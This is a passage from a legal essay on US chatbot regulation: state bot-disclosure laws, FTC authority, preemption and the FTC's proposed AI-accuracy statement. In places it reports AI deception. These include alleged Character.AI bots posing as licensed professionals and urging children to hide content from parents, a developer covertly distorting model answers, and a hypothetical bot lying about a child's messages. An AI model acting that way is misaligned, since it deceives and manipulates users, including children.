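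The same New York law treats conduct as outside the state if the user is physically elsewhere, which should help it survive a challenge, possibly from the federal government. According to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to contest state AI laws on interstate-commerce and First Amendment grounds. After *Ross*, the First Amendment is the greater threat to New York's rules on what a chatbot may say. Congress can displace state laws or approve ones that courts would otherwise strike down under the dormant Commerce Clause.

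### Expertise, gaps and distant operators

An agency that receives complaints from the whole country can see patterns that no single state would notice. This was part of Hartzog's case for the FTC, and the agency's orders to seven chatbot companies should add to its knowledge. But states can use that knowledge without giving up their own laws. Kelley Drye's *Consumer Protection Enforcement, Ballot Power, and Private Equity* explains that Maine's consumer protection act follows the FTC Act and that the state's courts use federal interpretations as guidance. If the FTC decided in a contested case that an unlabelled chat window misleads customers, Maine's courts would probably consider that decision.

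States have also developed expertise. The Illinois Attorney General says that several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful-death lawsuit, while the FTC opened its study of companion chatbots in September 2025. Colorado's attorney general published proposed rules in August 2026. Relying on one expert agency also means that its mistakes affect everyone. If the Rytr order was wrong to give toolmakers so much freedom, there would have been nowhere else to bring that case without state enforcement.

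People in states without bot laws have some protection, because every state has a general consumer protection act. Perkins Coie thinks an undisclosed bot may violate these acts. Cooley agrees in *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), but calls the merits of such claims "questionable". The eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection laws and, according to Levy, allege that ChatGPT hurt children and deceived adults. Thirty of the 40 attorneys general in the Character.AI bankruptcy came from places without one of the 12 companion-chatbot laws.

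Proof is still harder without a specific law. Maine's attorney general can obtain an order against a misleading chatbot by showing that it might pass as human and carried no clear notice. In a state without such a law, the attorney general would also have to show, under most general acts, that customers cared. A federal rule would remove that extra requirement and give the state's residents the same notice that Mainers get. Supporters of state action have a good answer to the complaints about cost but not to this argument, because state experimentation cannot protect people in a state that never passes a law.

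The hardest part of enforcement is sometimes reaching the operator. A state court needs jurisdiction over the defendant, which usually means that the company did business with the state's residents. OpenAI does, but an anonymous operator running fake dating profiles from abroad may be impossible to identify or sue. The FTC has more tools than the states for reaching foreign operators. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets it exchange information with foreign agencies and confirms that it can pursue foreign conduct likely to injure Americans, although those powers expire in September 2027 unless Congress renews them. The FTC has obtained refunds from an English company, JDI Dating.

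A fraudster in a country that refuses to cooperate may escape the FTC as well as California. Joint action can work against companies within reach, as it did when the FTC and 13 states settled with the Canadian operator of Ashley Madison. The difficulty of catching foreign fraudsters is a reason to fund the FTC properly, not to stop states from suing the companies they can find.

### What states add

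States have acted much faster than Congress. California enacted SB 1001 the same year Senator Feinstein introduced her unsuccessful federal bot bill. New York's law on minors takes effect 65 days after Hochul signed it, while the FTC needed about two years for each of the rules it finished in 2024. But acting quickly has drawbacks. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare, and California's bot law still doesn't specify who enforces it eight years later.

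States can also try different rules. Utah requires an answer when the customer asks, Maine requires notice when the customer might be mistaken, and New York requires repeated notices whatever the customer believes. Comparing the three could show whether repeating the notice helps anyone, but only if someone measures the results. SB 243 is a start, since it requires companies to report, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services. This argument is also in tension with the reply about costs, because if companies handle differing state laws by following the strictest rule everywhere, users in every state get the same chatbot and there are no differences to compare.

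The most important advantage a state law can have over Section 5 is that it can allow private lawsuits. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, lets an injured user recover at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees. A company that failed once to notify each of 20,000 injured users could owe $20 million, even if no public agency acted. That could also encourage lawyers to look for technical omissions. Requiring an actual injury gives companies some protection against such suits, because a user who always knew that his companion was software would struggle to explain how a missing notice harmed him.

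With more enforcers, more officials can also notice a problem and act on it. In the Character.AI bankruptcy, a coalition of attorneys general pointed out that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily, so a buyer could remove the restrictions, and they reserved the right to challenge any sale. The coalition included California and New York as well as Mississippi and South Carolina. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), Character.AI's chatbots had posed as licensed professionals and encouraged children to hide content from their parents. These claims, like those in the OpenAI suit, remain allegations.

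Fifty states could take enforcement action, but there is no guarantee that any will. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, argued that California had made a mistake by cutting a section of SB 1001 that would have required platforms to investigate reported bots within 72 hours. Without it, he thought, the state would have to rely on already stretched resources. California's attorney general appears to have brought no public case under the law since then.

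States can also enforce the law when the FTC is unwilling to. The agency now has two commissioners, whom a president can fire, and in Levy's account President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. State attorneys general do not answer to him, but they are political too, and voters elect 43 of them. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general used the state's consumer protection law to demand records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some of their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A partisan state official has less reach than a partisan FTC, but a company that wants to offer one product nationwide may change it everywhere to satisfy that official.

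### A federal minimum, a uniform rule or shared enforcement

Suppose Congress required companion chatbots to give one notice at the start of each conversation. If this were a federal minimum, users in Mississippi would gain a notice, and Washington could keep its reminders every three hours. A uniform rule would instead displace Washington's reminders, and users everywhere would see one notice. Under either approach, Congress could also share enforcement with the states, which would let Washington's attorney general sue over the federal notice if the FTC did not.

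Congress combined a largely uniform rule with shared enforcement in the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which governs commercial email. The act displaced a stricter California law that would have required senders to get consent first. It still allowed state laws against falsity and deception in email and let state attorneys general enforce parts of the federal law.

| Argument | Design it supports | Reason |
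| --- | --- | --- |
| Bots cannot tell where users are | Uniform rule | The same label is right everywhere |
| Differing duties raise costs | Uniform rule | A minimum lets states keep adding duties |
| One agency builds expertise | Any of the three | The FTC can interpret a federal rule whoever else enforces it |
| Some states have no bot law | Federal minimum | Everyone gets a notice and nobody loses a stronger protection |
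| Distant operators are hard to reach | Any of the three | The FTC can pursue them without displacing state law |
| States act quickly and can experiment | Federal minimum | States can respond to new problems without waiting for Congress |
| States allow private lawsuits | Federal minimum | State remedies survive |
| States supply more enforcers and insure against a weak FTC | Shared enforcement | Attorneys general can act when the FTC does not |

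Only two of the five arguments for federal action require Congress to displace state law, and the one about location matters mainly for labels. Congress could address it by setting the wording and timing of a national AI label and declaring that a company using it satisfies every state's labeling duty, much as Utah's safe harbor does within Utah. States could still regulate how companion chatbots treat children, and their attorneys general could enforce the label. Companies would gain less from this than they want, because most of the expense comes from age checks and differing definitions of a companion chatbot.

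A fully uniform rule would also reduce those costs, but its value to consumers would depend on what Congress put in it. The cost argument that Dunstan and colleagues quote was made in support of a moratorium, under which states would stop enforcing certain AI laws while a national framework developed. Until that framework was in place, Mainers could lose their notice with nothing to replace it. The costs of differing rules therefore support adopting a single rule rather than going without one.

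Uniformity could also make a weak remedy permanent. In the British political experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions weakened its influence, but an AI label did not. If Congress made the label the only disclosure that anyone could require, no state could try requiring disclosure of the instructions.

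## Whether the FTC Act overrides state chatbot laws

Companies that want a single national AI rule usually ask Congress for one. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a way around Congress, a policy statement under which Section 5 of the FTC Act already overrides some state AI laws. The argument has serious gaps even for Colorado's AI law, the FTC's main example, and it barely applies to a law that requires bots to disclose that they are bots.

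### Express, field and conflict preemption

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes the displacement into a statute, as it did for most state laws on commercial email. In field preemption, federal law covers a subject so completely that states have no room to regulate it. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* gives nuclear safety as an example.

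Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both a state law and a federal one, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) involved the first kind of conflict. Federal rules barred makers of generic drugs from changing their labels on their own, so patients could not sue them under state law for failing to add a stronger warning. Courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law in areas that states have long regulated, such as consumer protection.

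Section 5 has no express preemption clause. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, wrote in a March letter that "Section 5, by its terms, preempts no state law". Section 5 also does not occupy the field. State Little FTC Acts have long operated beside it, and the FTC often enforces alongside the states, as it did against Ashley Madison. Section 5 could therefore override a state chatbot law only where the two conflict.

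The FTC's rules have displaced state law only narrowly. According to IAPP, the Credit Practices Rule of the 1980s banned some aggressive debt collection tactics that state laws allowed. Creditors sued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule because the FTC had limited the rule's effect to direct conflicts with state law. Under the FTC's *Preemption* (2009), a clause in its rule on oil market manipulation, a state law that gives equal or greater protection does not conflict with the rule.

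### From the executive order to the proposed statement

Congress twice considered and dropped a ban on state AI regulation in 2025. On December 11, about a week after the second attempt failed, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order created the Justice Department task force on state AI laws and called for an FCC proceeding and a legislative proposal. It also directed the FTC's chairman to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

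The order gave the FTC 90 days, but the agency took more than six months. It released its proposal on July 1, 2026, after a 2–0 vote to publish it for comment. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) called the request for comments a "curious step", since a policy statement is normally the least binding guidance an agency issues. Ferguson said the comments would help the commission "formulate a final policy", according to the FTC.

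The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the agency appears not to have adopted a final version by early December.

### The FTC's argument and Colorado's law

The FTC argues that companies have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that their AI systems try to do what users ask as well as technology and resources allow, so buyers don't expect a company to steer answers toward some other goal without telling them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) gives the agency's example, a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". Errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count as steering.

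The FTC argues that a company's reason for steering is irrelevant, so complying with a state law does not excuse it. It concludes that Section 5 overrides a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers, because such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. The FTC objected that the law covered disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral harms one protected group more than others, and that it did so even when the harm came from a customer's foreseeable use of the product. According to the executive order, the law made companies "embed ideological bias" in their models. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the law contained no such requirement.

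Colorado had replaced that law by the time the FTC published its proposal. The legislature passed the new one, SB 26-189, in May, weeks before the original was due to take effect. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes SB 26-189 as a lighter framework focused on disclosure.

The new law applies from January 1, 2027, to automated tools that materially influence important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes systems not intended for those uses, so it would not cover Emma. Developers must supply documentation, and the businesses using their tools must notify the people affected.

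The FTC's remaining complaint is that the new law may allow developers to be held liable for discrimination by their customers. The agency suggests that a developer worried about this might make its product less accurate and hide the change. In a joint comment, the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) answer that the law only divides fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or contracted for. This is close to Ferguson's position on toolmakers in the Rytr case.

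The argument also confuses pressure to deceive with a requirement to deceive. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) reports the FTC's claim that Colorado's law "may pressure" companies to suppress accuracy, but the preemption claim is about laws that *require* deception. Plenty of laws give companies a motive to lie. A tax on sugary drinks, for example, gives a manufacturer a reason to understate the sugar, but that doesn't put the tax in conflict with the ban on deception.

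### What companies promise and buyers expect

The FTC's critics accept several of its premises. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5, that motive is irrelevant and that fine print cannot correct a misleading impression. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021 and is now at TechFreedom, wrote in a personal capacity. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center wary of heavy regulation, dislikes a patchwork of state rules, as the FTC does. Even the three advocacy groups accept that obeying a state law is no defense to breaking a federal one.

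Sayyed and the advocacy groups disagree with the FTC about what AI companies have promised. The agency relies on slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket", which Sayyed considers puffery, the exaggerated sales talk that deception law ignores. He argues that the FTC needs surveys or similar evidence about each company's claims and cannot infer one promise for the whole industry. The advocacy groups add that the FTC's own examples differ. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate, and secure", so customers have been told that the two products have different aims.

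ICLE relies instead on the companies' warnings, such as OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". This is a weaker reply, because customers can't learn from a warning about mistakes that the developer has steered the system. They can accept that it is sometimes wrong and still object to being deliberately misled for someone else's benefit.

The evidence about what buyers expect is thin too. The FTC cites a figure that users accept AI answers unchecked more than 90 percent of the time. Sayyed replies that this shows that people rely on the answers, not what they believe about how a company trained its model. The FTC concedes that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this. It also admits that the line between bias and acceptable design "may be difficult to draw".

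EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from consumer expectations. It argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state civil rights law, so a system designed to comply should not surprise them. EPIC cites a poll in which 75 percent of people wanted companies that use AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate. This evidence has much the same weakness as the FTC's, because people can support a requirement without assuming that it already exists, and a user in Texas has no reason to expect Colorado's rules to shape the answers she gets.

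EPIC also argues, more convincingly, that algorithmic discrimination is often an unfair practice under Section 5, and cites the FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid over facial recognition in its stores. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain had not tested how accurate the matches were, and that the resulting harm fell especially on women and on Black, Asian and Latino customers. Rite Aid settled, so the case is not a precedent, but it shows that a company can reduce bias by making a system *more* accurate. The FTC leaves this possibility out of its account of Colorado.

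Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of improper steering involve "equity" and left-wing ideology, while it exempts refusals to produce legally unprotected content and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Undisclosed safety limits also steer users away from what they wanted. Sayyed would let the FTC act against any undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, if evidence showed that consumers expected something else and that the difference mattered to them.

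### Whether a company can obey both laws

Even if the FTC is right about the promises and the expectations, it still has to find a conflict with state law, and its own account of disclosure makes that difficult. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the FTC accepts that a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by being truthful about its model's aims.

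A developer might advertise that its hiring software predicts with 82 percent accuracy which applicants will stay for a year. To reduce the risk of discrimination claims in Colorado, it stops the software from using applicants' home addresses, which can reveal race, and accuracy falls to 80 percent. Continuing to advertise 82 percent would deceive customers, but the developer can comply with both Colorado law and the FTC Act by changing the figure to 80 and explaining that the software ignores addresses.

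Sayyed makes the same point in general terms. A company deceives when what it says doesn't match what it sells, so it can change its product for Colorado and then describe it accurately. ICLE knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with Section 5. A state law would conflict with Section 5 if it required a company to make a false statement or forbade the company to disclose how it had changed its product. The FTC has not identified a law that does either.

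The FTC could fall back on obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter outlines an argument that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely, because they push developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. The argument has some merit, since a developer may not know exactly how training against bias has changed millions of possible answers, and the FTC wants the disclosure to be as prominent and persistent as the impression it corrects. Arnold & Porter also notes that it is unclear whether a general statement would be enough, such as one saying that the system complies with anti-discrimination law.

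Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure is not enough for obstacle preemption. ICLE adds that Section 5 is broad, depends on the facts of each case and has long coexisted with state law, so it is hard to interpret it as containing an unstated limit on the states. ICLE also quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's warning in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) that judges must look for any preemptive purpose in a statute's text and structure. The FTC is also partly responsible for the difficulty of disclosure, because much of the supposed obstacle would disappear if it accepted a plain factual notice.

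The First Amendment complicates the use of disclosure but does not rule it out. The advocacy groups object to making a company announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, which they regard as forcing it to profess a belief. Sayyed shares the concern but points out that a company can obey both laws by describing its design voluntarily and in its own words.

### The legal force of a policy statement

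The FTC cannot displace a state law by publishing a policy statement, however strong its argument for preemption. Section 18 of the FTC Act separates general statements of policy from trade regulation rules, and only the rules bind companies. In a policy statement, the agency explains how it reads the law and which cases it may bring.

The advocacy groups compare the FTC's proposal to the FCC's experience with internet service. In 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement on open access to the internet. Three years later it relied on the statement's principles in an order against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file-sharing. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit wrote that "policy statements are just that—statements of policy" and threw the order out because the FCC had not tied it to a duty that Congress had given the agency.

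A judge deciding whether Section 5 preempts a state law could still consider the FTC's views. Under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the weight of an agency's opinion on preemption depends on its thoroughness, consistency and persuasiveness. The FTC invited comments, but its preemption analysis is only a few sentences long and cites one case, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Michigan law requiring natural gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing long-term securities. It did so because Congress had given a federal agency comprehensive control over interstate gas companies, whereas Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable control over AI.

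The critics disagree about whether a formal rule would work. Sayyed thinks the FTC could pursue binding, preemptive obligations through the Section 18 procedure. The advocacy groups think that even a rule could not set national standards for AI outputs, because under the major-questions doctrine courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency powers of such economic and political importance. The Credit Practices Rule partly supports Sayyed's view. A rule defining a specific deceptive practice could override a state law that required the practice, but a general federal standard of AI "accuracy" would go much further.

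The proposal may affect companies anyway. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) sensibly advises them to consider whether complying with state AI laws could change what users expect from a model's answers. EPIC fears that some companies will ignore the state laws to avoid an FTC investigation. That would be a large risk, because a nonbinding document would give them little protection if the state sued.

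### A duty to say "I am a bot"

The FTC's theory hardly applies to bot-disclosure laws. If Maine requires the filter company to put "AI assistant" above Emma's first message, the company is saying something true, and saying it cannot violate a ban on deception. The executive order targets laws that alter truthful outputs. A label does not change Emma's answers, and a ban on claiming to be human prevents only a false answer.

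A label required by state law could become false in unusual cases. If an employee takes over the chat while the banner still reads "AI assistant", customers may think they are writing to software and say things they would not tell a person. But the company can add a notice that an employee has joined. The state law would conflict with the FTC Act only if it prohibited that notice.

Some companion-chatbot laws do change what a bot says, and New York's 12-hour limit on using what a child has shared comes closest to fitting the FTC's theory. If a girl asks on Tuesday evening what she said about her sister on Monday, the most accurate answer may now be illegal. The chatbot would deceive her if it replied "You never mentioned her," but it would comply with both New York's law and the FTC Act if it replied "I can't use what you told me yesterday."

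A company could instead argue for obstacle preemption on the ground that federal law deliberately leaves sellers free to stay silent. The FTC does not treat a pure omission as deceptive. The company could cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which federal safety regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraint systems. The Supreme Court held that this choice blocked a state lawsuit over a car without an airbag.

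The comparison fails because the regulators in *Geier* had written a binding standard that protected the carmakers' choice. The FTC has no such rule for bots, and its decision not to treat silence as deceptive does not give companies a federal right to be silent. If the FTC adopted a bot rule that deliberately exempted some chats, such as those for customer service, companies would have a stronger argument against Maine's label. A clause like the one in the oil market rule would prevent that argument.

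### Proposals to bar state AI laws generally

Congress can override state chatbot laws, though the FTC probably cannot. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and Ted Cruz championed the idea in the Senate. TechFreedom (2025) quotes two supporters who described the moratorium as "an act of express preemption", which would have avoided the legal problems with the FTC's theory. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to oppose it, according to EPIC, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill. Thirty-six attorneys general objected in November, and Republican leaders left it out.

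The exemptions in these proposals matter a great deal for bots. The House version exempted generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology. A late Senate compromise would have cut the moratorium to five years. It also would have expressly exempted general laws on unfair or deceptive practices unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, a phrase that companies and states would have litigated for years.

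The White House has kept asking Congress for legislation. Executive Order 14365 called for a federal framework that would preempt conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety but not for consumer protection. The framework that the White House published in March 2026 would leave states more authority, letting them keep enforcing general laws that prohibit fraud and protect consumers and children. As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have enacted a general bar on state AI laws.

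An exemption for general consumer protection law would preserve the little FTC Acts but might not preserve Maine's chatbot law, which applies only to chatbots. Without that law, Maine's attorney general could still sue the company behind Emma under the state's general act but would have to prove materiality. A bill could preserve Maine's chatbot law by also exempting state laws that require a bot to disclose what it is.
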